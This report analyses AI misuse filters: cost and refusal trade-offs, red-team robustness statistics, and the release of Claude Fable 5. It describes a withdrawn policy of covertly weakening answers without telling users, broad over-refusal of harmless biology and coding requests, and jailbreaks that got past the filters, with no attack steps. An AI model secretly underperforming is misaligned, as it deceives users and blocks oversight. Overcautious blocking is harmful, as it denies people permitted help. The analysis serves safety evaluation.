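| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Lower is better in every column. The cascade beats the previous generation and the exchange classifier on all three measures, so it dominates both. The production system needs less computing than the cascade and has fewer vulnerabilities per query, but it refuses more exchanges. Neither dominates the other, and these two form the Pareto front. Cunningham and colleagues say the production system has the best trade-off, a judgement that depends on how the three measures are weighted. On 10 million exchanges, the production system would refuse 1,400 more than the cascade and need about an eighth of the computing.

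The cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient main filter accounts for a factor of 3, and the two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Anthropic's original system, from January 2025, refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. The first row of the table is a later version of that design, with a refusal rate of 0.073%. Refusals fell by about a third from the first row to the last, but the drop from 0.38% to 0.050% also includes improvements made before this comparison. The 23% can't be compared directly with the table's 100, because the 23% is relative to the cost of the protected model and the 100 is relative to the cost of the last-generation filters.

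### How firm the robustness ranking is

The vulnerability rates look precise but rest on very few findings. If findings are rare and independent, a Poisson distribution describes their number, and it gives a 95% interval for each rate:

| System | Findings | Queries | 95% interval per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
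| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

For example, the cascade's five findings are consistent with a true average of 1.6 to 11.7, and dividing these bounds by 569 gives its interval. All four intervals overlap.

Direct comparisons also give the ranking only weak support. The cascade and the production system had six findings between them, and the production system received 26% of their combined queries. If the two were equally robust, the production system would have one finding or none 51% of the time. Even in the comparison with the last generation, where the two systems had 14 findings between them, chance alone would give the production system a result this good about 15% of the time. If the true rates of the cascade and the production system were exactly as measured, testers would need about 3.8 million queries on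 each to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The test conditions also differed. The last-generation filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little because robustness depends mainly on the filter, but they also changed the payments and the target questions before testing the cascade. Counting queries has another drawback, because a red-teamer who sends many near-identical attempts lowers the measured rate without making the system safer.

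Other evidence favours the newer designs. Paid red-teamers found four attacks that got the last generation to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the cascade or the production system. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks on the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

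The Pareto front stays the same if the doubtful robustness scores are treated as tied. The cascade still uses less computing and refuses less often than the first two systems, and the production system uses less computing than the cascade but refuses more often. A buyer can rely on the savings in computing, but the claim that the production system is the hardest to break needs more testing.

### Claude Fable 5 and its strict filters

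On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5, the same model behind stricter filters, went to the public. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), explains why the filters were broad. The model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to help criminals, who would have a financial incentive to bypass its safeguards. Defenders and biologists also ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly, so it accepted filters it knew would catch harmless requests.

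The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, handles flagged requests, and the user sees a notice. When other companies connect their own software, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason, and the companies have to set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If the pharmacy chain built its assistant on Fable 5 and forgot this step, a customer with a flagged question would get no answer.

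Anthropic put the share of sessions with any fallback at under 5%. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges in the earlier tests, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.26% chance of being flagged, about 5% of 20-exchange sessions would be affected. The overall share also hides differences between subjects. Most requests about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback, while a user with legal questions might never see one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer was switched to the weaker model for asking what protein is, although the same question later got a normal answer.

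A standard over-refusal test barely detects this. In the system card, Fable 5 with its filters active refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), and 0.49% on the Claude website. The prompts may rarely involve the filtered subjects, or the test may not count answers from Opus 4.8 as refusals. Either way, testers should report fallbacks separately from refusals.

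The evidence on robustness is better than for most released systems, but uneven. Participants in a public competition made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two attacks that worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one every 330 hours. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, and could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

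An automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made faster progress than the competitors. Within hours it had a jailbreak for single questions, and about two days later the attack sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task. The institute was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

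Strict filters also made the model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks. Retention would pose the same problem for the pharmacy's prescription records, so this safeguard could conflict with its privacy requirement.

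### Hidden limits and their withdrawal

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to them without telling the user, using methods that included altered prompts and steering, according to the original system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected 30% or more of their requests.

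Anthropic's first reason was its worry about speeding up other developers whose models might be as risky as its own but less well protected. Its second was a technical argument for secrecy, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic argued that attackers can probe a visible filter to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden filter can be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner.

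Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects their arguments. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the view that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared for work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease that depends on AI research.

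When a system conceals its interventions, a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is weak or the system withheld a better answer, so they cannot rephrase, appeal or try another model. Each wrongful intervention therefore does more harm than a visible one, which raises *B* and calls for a higher threshold. Concealment also makes the false-positive rate impossible to check from outside, because users don't know when to complain.

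Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. Requests on the subject now fall back visibly to an Opus model. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made the wrong trade-off and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters, as Anthropic's own argument about visible filters implied. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred no restriction at all. The reversal answers the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic still decides which rivals' work its best model will help with.

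### Moving the line after launch

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, *M* was small for this miss, but this is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company had a strong interest in getting its models back on sale.

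Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In the same post, Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 a much wider "safety margin" than earlier models, meaning that the filter blocks more requests that are probably harmless. Because of this margin, a minor jailbreak may get past the filter without reaching anything dangerous.

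Anthropic later published four categories of cybersecurity work, which put into practice the idea of thresholds that vary with severity. The filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as developing malicious software. They are also meant to block high-risk dual uses, such as authorised penetration tests, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. They allow much low-risk dual use but still block a large share of it as a safety margin. Blocking harmless work, such as debugging, counts as an error.

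The biggest change was in biology, where Fable 5 had started with almost all questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a filter with rewritten rules and new training data that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't report how much the filter missed before and after the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a more accurate filter and how much from a looser standard for what to block.

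### Who should set the balance

A developer sees attacks across all its customers and knows the most about what its model can do, which qualifies it to set thresholds for the most serious harms. It also has commercial interests. A filter against building rival models may use the same technology as a filter against bioweapons, but it needs more outside review because it also protects the developer's market position.

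The pharmacy chain knows its customers better than the developer does. It can see that questions about overdoses are routine for its staff and that Polish speakers are blocked too often. But if an attacker uses its assistant to plan a crime elsewhere, the chain suffers little of the harm, so it has too little reason to be strict about such misuse. Users know their own purposes best, but some of them are attackers, so users cannot safely set the filter threshold, though they can choose the length or tone of an answer.

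Regulators can represent people who are harmed but are neither customers nor shareholders. Their tools can be blunt, as the June order showed when a dispute over one technique cut off every user for more than two weeks. Regulators are better placed to set maximum rates for severe harms, require outside testing and make companies disclose error rates than to adjust individual filters.

These roles are compatible if each party can only tighten the limits set above it. The regulator sets the outer limits, the developer sets the filters for severe harms within them, and the chain adds its own rules and chooses among the remaining options. Because the chain cannot loosen a filter that is too strict, it also needs a way to report false blocks to the developer and get a response.

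### Verified access for professionals

A filter with a single threshold treats a toxicologist and a poisoner alike when they send the same words. Verified access lets the filter take the sender into account. Suppose certain features are 1,000 times as common in harmful requests as in legitimate ones. If one public request in 100,000 is harmful, a public request with those features has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If only one in 10 million requests from verified pharmacists is harmful, the chance is about 0.01%. With the chain's threshold of 0.2% for the prescription rules, the filter should block the public request and allow the pharmacist's. Wrongly blocking a pharmacist may also do more harm than wrongly blocking a member of the public, which would justify a higher threshold for pharmacists.

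Anthropic runs several schemes of this kind, including Mythos 5 itself. People whose defensive security work triggers the filters can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers looser biology filters to professionals in that field. The successor models keep the same split, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September.

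The advantage disappears if attackers can obtain verified accounts. If stolen logins raised the rate of harmful requests among "pharmacists" to one in 100,000, the chain would have no reason to treat them differently from the public. The chain should therefore confirm identity through the staff login, record what verified users ask and withdraw access quickly. Claiming a profession in the chat is not enough, and in the Scale AI study claims of permission even backfired.

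Verification also shuts people out, since a large hospital can complete the paperwork more easily than a student, an independent researcher or a clinic in a country the developer knows little about. The developer should record who applies, who gets access and how long approval takes, and treat gaps between groups on these measures as seriously as gaps in accuracy.

### Release gates

A release gate turns limits into a decision. Before testing, the team writes down what the system must achieve, and if the system misses any limit, it does not go live, however well it scores elsewhere. The pharmacy's gate applies to the whole system with its filter on:

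| Measure | Limit | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | At least 85% | 87.6%, ±1.4 points | Pass |
| Attack success, new attackers | At most 15% | 3%, ±1.1 points | Pass |
| Over-refusal | At most 3% | 2.9%, ±0.7 points | Not shown |
| Harmful answers | At most 1 in 1,000 | None in 3,000 | Pass |
| Language gap | At most 5 points | 2 points, ±3 | Pass, just |

The measured over-refusal rate is below its limit, but the true rate could be 3.6%. The team can test more requests, or raise the filter's threshold to 0.9, which would lower over-refusal to about 2.6% but let attack success rise to 6%. With 10,000 requests, the margin of error at that threshold would be about 0.3 points, and the system would pass. The team would then choose the more permissive filter for the chain, even though the stricter one looked better before they accounted for margins of error.

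A gate matters most when a company would lose money by enforcing it. Suppose the chain has advertised a launch date, and a late update raises task accuracy to 93% but produces 12 harmful answers in 3,000 conversations, four times the limit. The chain has to launch without the update or postpone, even though the update would give more customers correct answers. If its managers waive the limit to keep the date, the gate no longer constrains what the chain releases.

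The gate for Fable 5's release is harder to judge. Anthropic had withheld the first model of this class from the public in April and said it would release such models generally once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. The system card states that the filters should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. By the launch, the UK institute had partly broken them in about that time, though without a universal jailbreak, and was still working on it. Whether the filters met the standard depends on what counts as withstanding an attack, which should be defined before the results come in.

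### When to measure again

An operating point can become outdated when conditions change after the tests used to set it. Some changes are obvious, such as a new model, while others happen outside the chain. In its draft scale for jailbreak severity, Anthropic scores what an attacker gains relative to the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak that would once have ranked as serious can drop to zero when ordinary scanners do the same job. Missing it then does less harm, so a filter that was right last year may now be too strict.

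| Event | What the team should measure again |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the main model or the fallback model | Every measure behind the release gate |
| Someone changes the filter, its written rules or its threshold | Missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests together |
| Someone reports a new kind of jailbreak | Success of that attack and close variants, then over-refusal after the fix |
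| The assistant gains a new power, such as placing orders | Prompt injection, and the cost of a miss |
| The chain adds a language, a country or a new group of customers | Accuracy and blocks for each group, and the share of harmful requests |
| Complaints or successful appeals rise | False blocks, by subject and by group |
| Freely available tools match what the filter protects | The cost of a miss, and so the threshold |
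| A law or one of the chain's own limits changes | Which systems and settings still qualify |
| Three months pass without any of these | Attack success with a fresh adaptive attacker |
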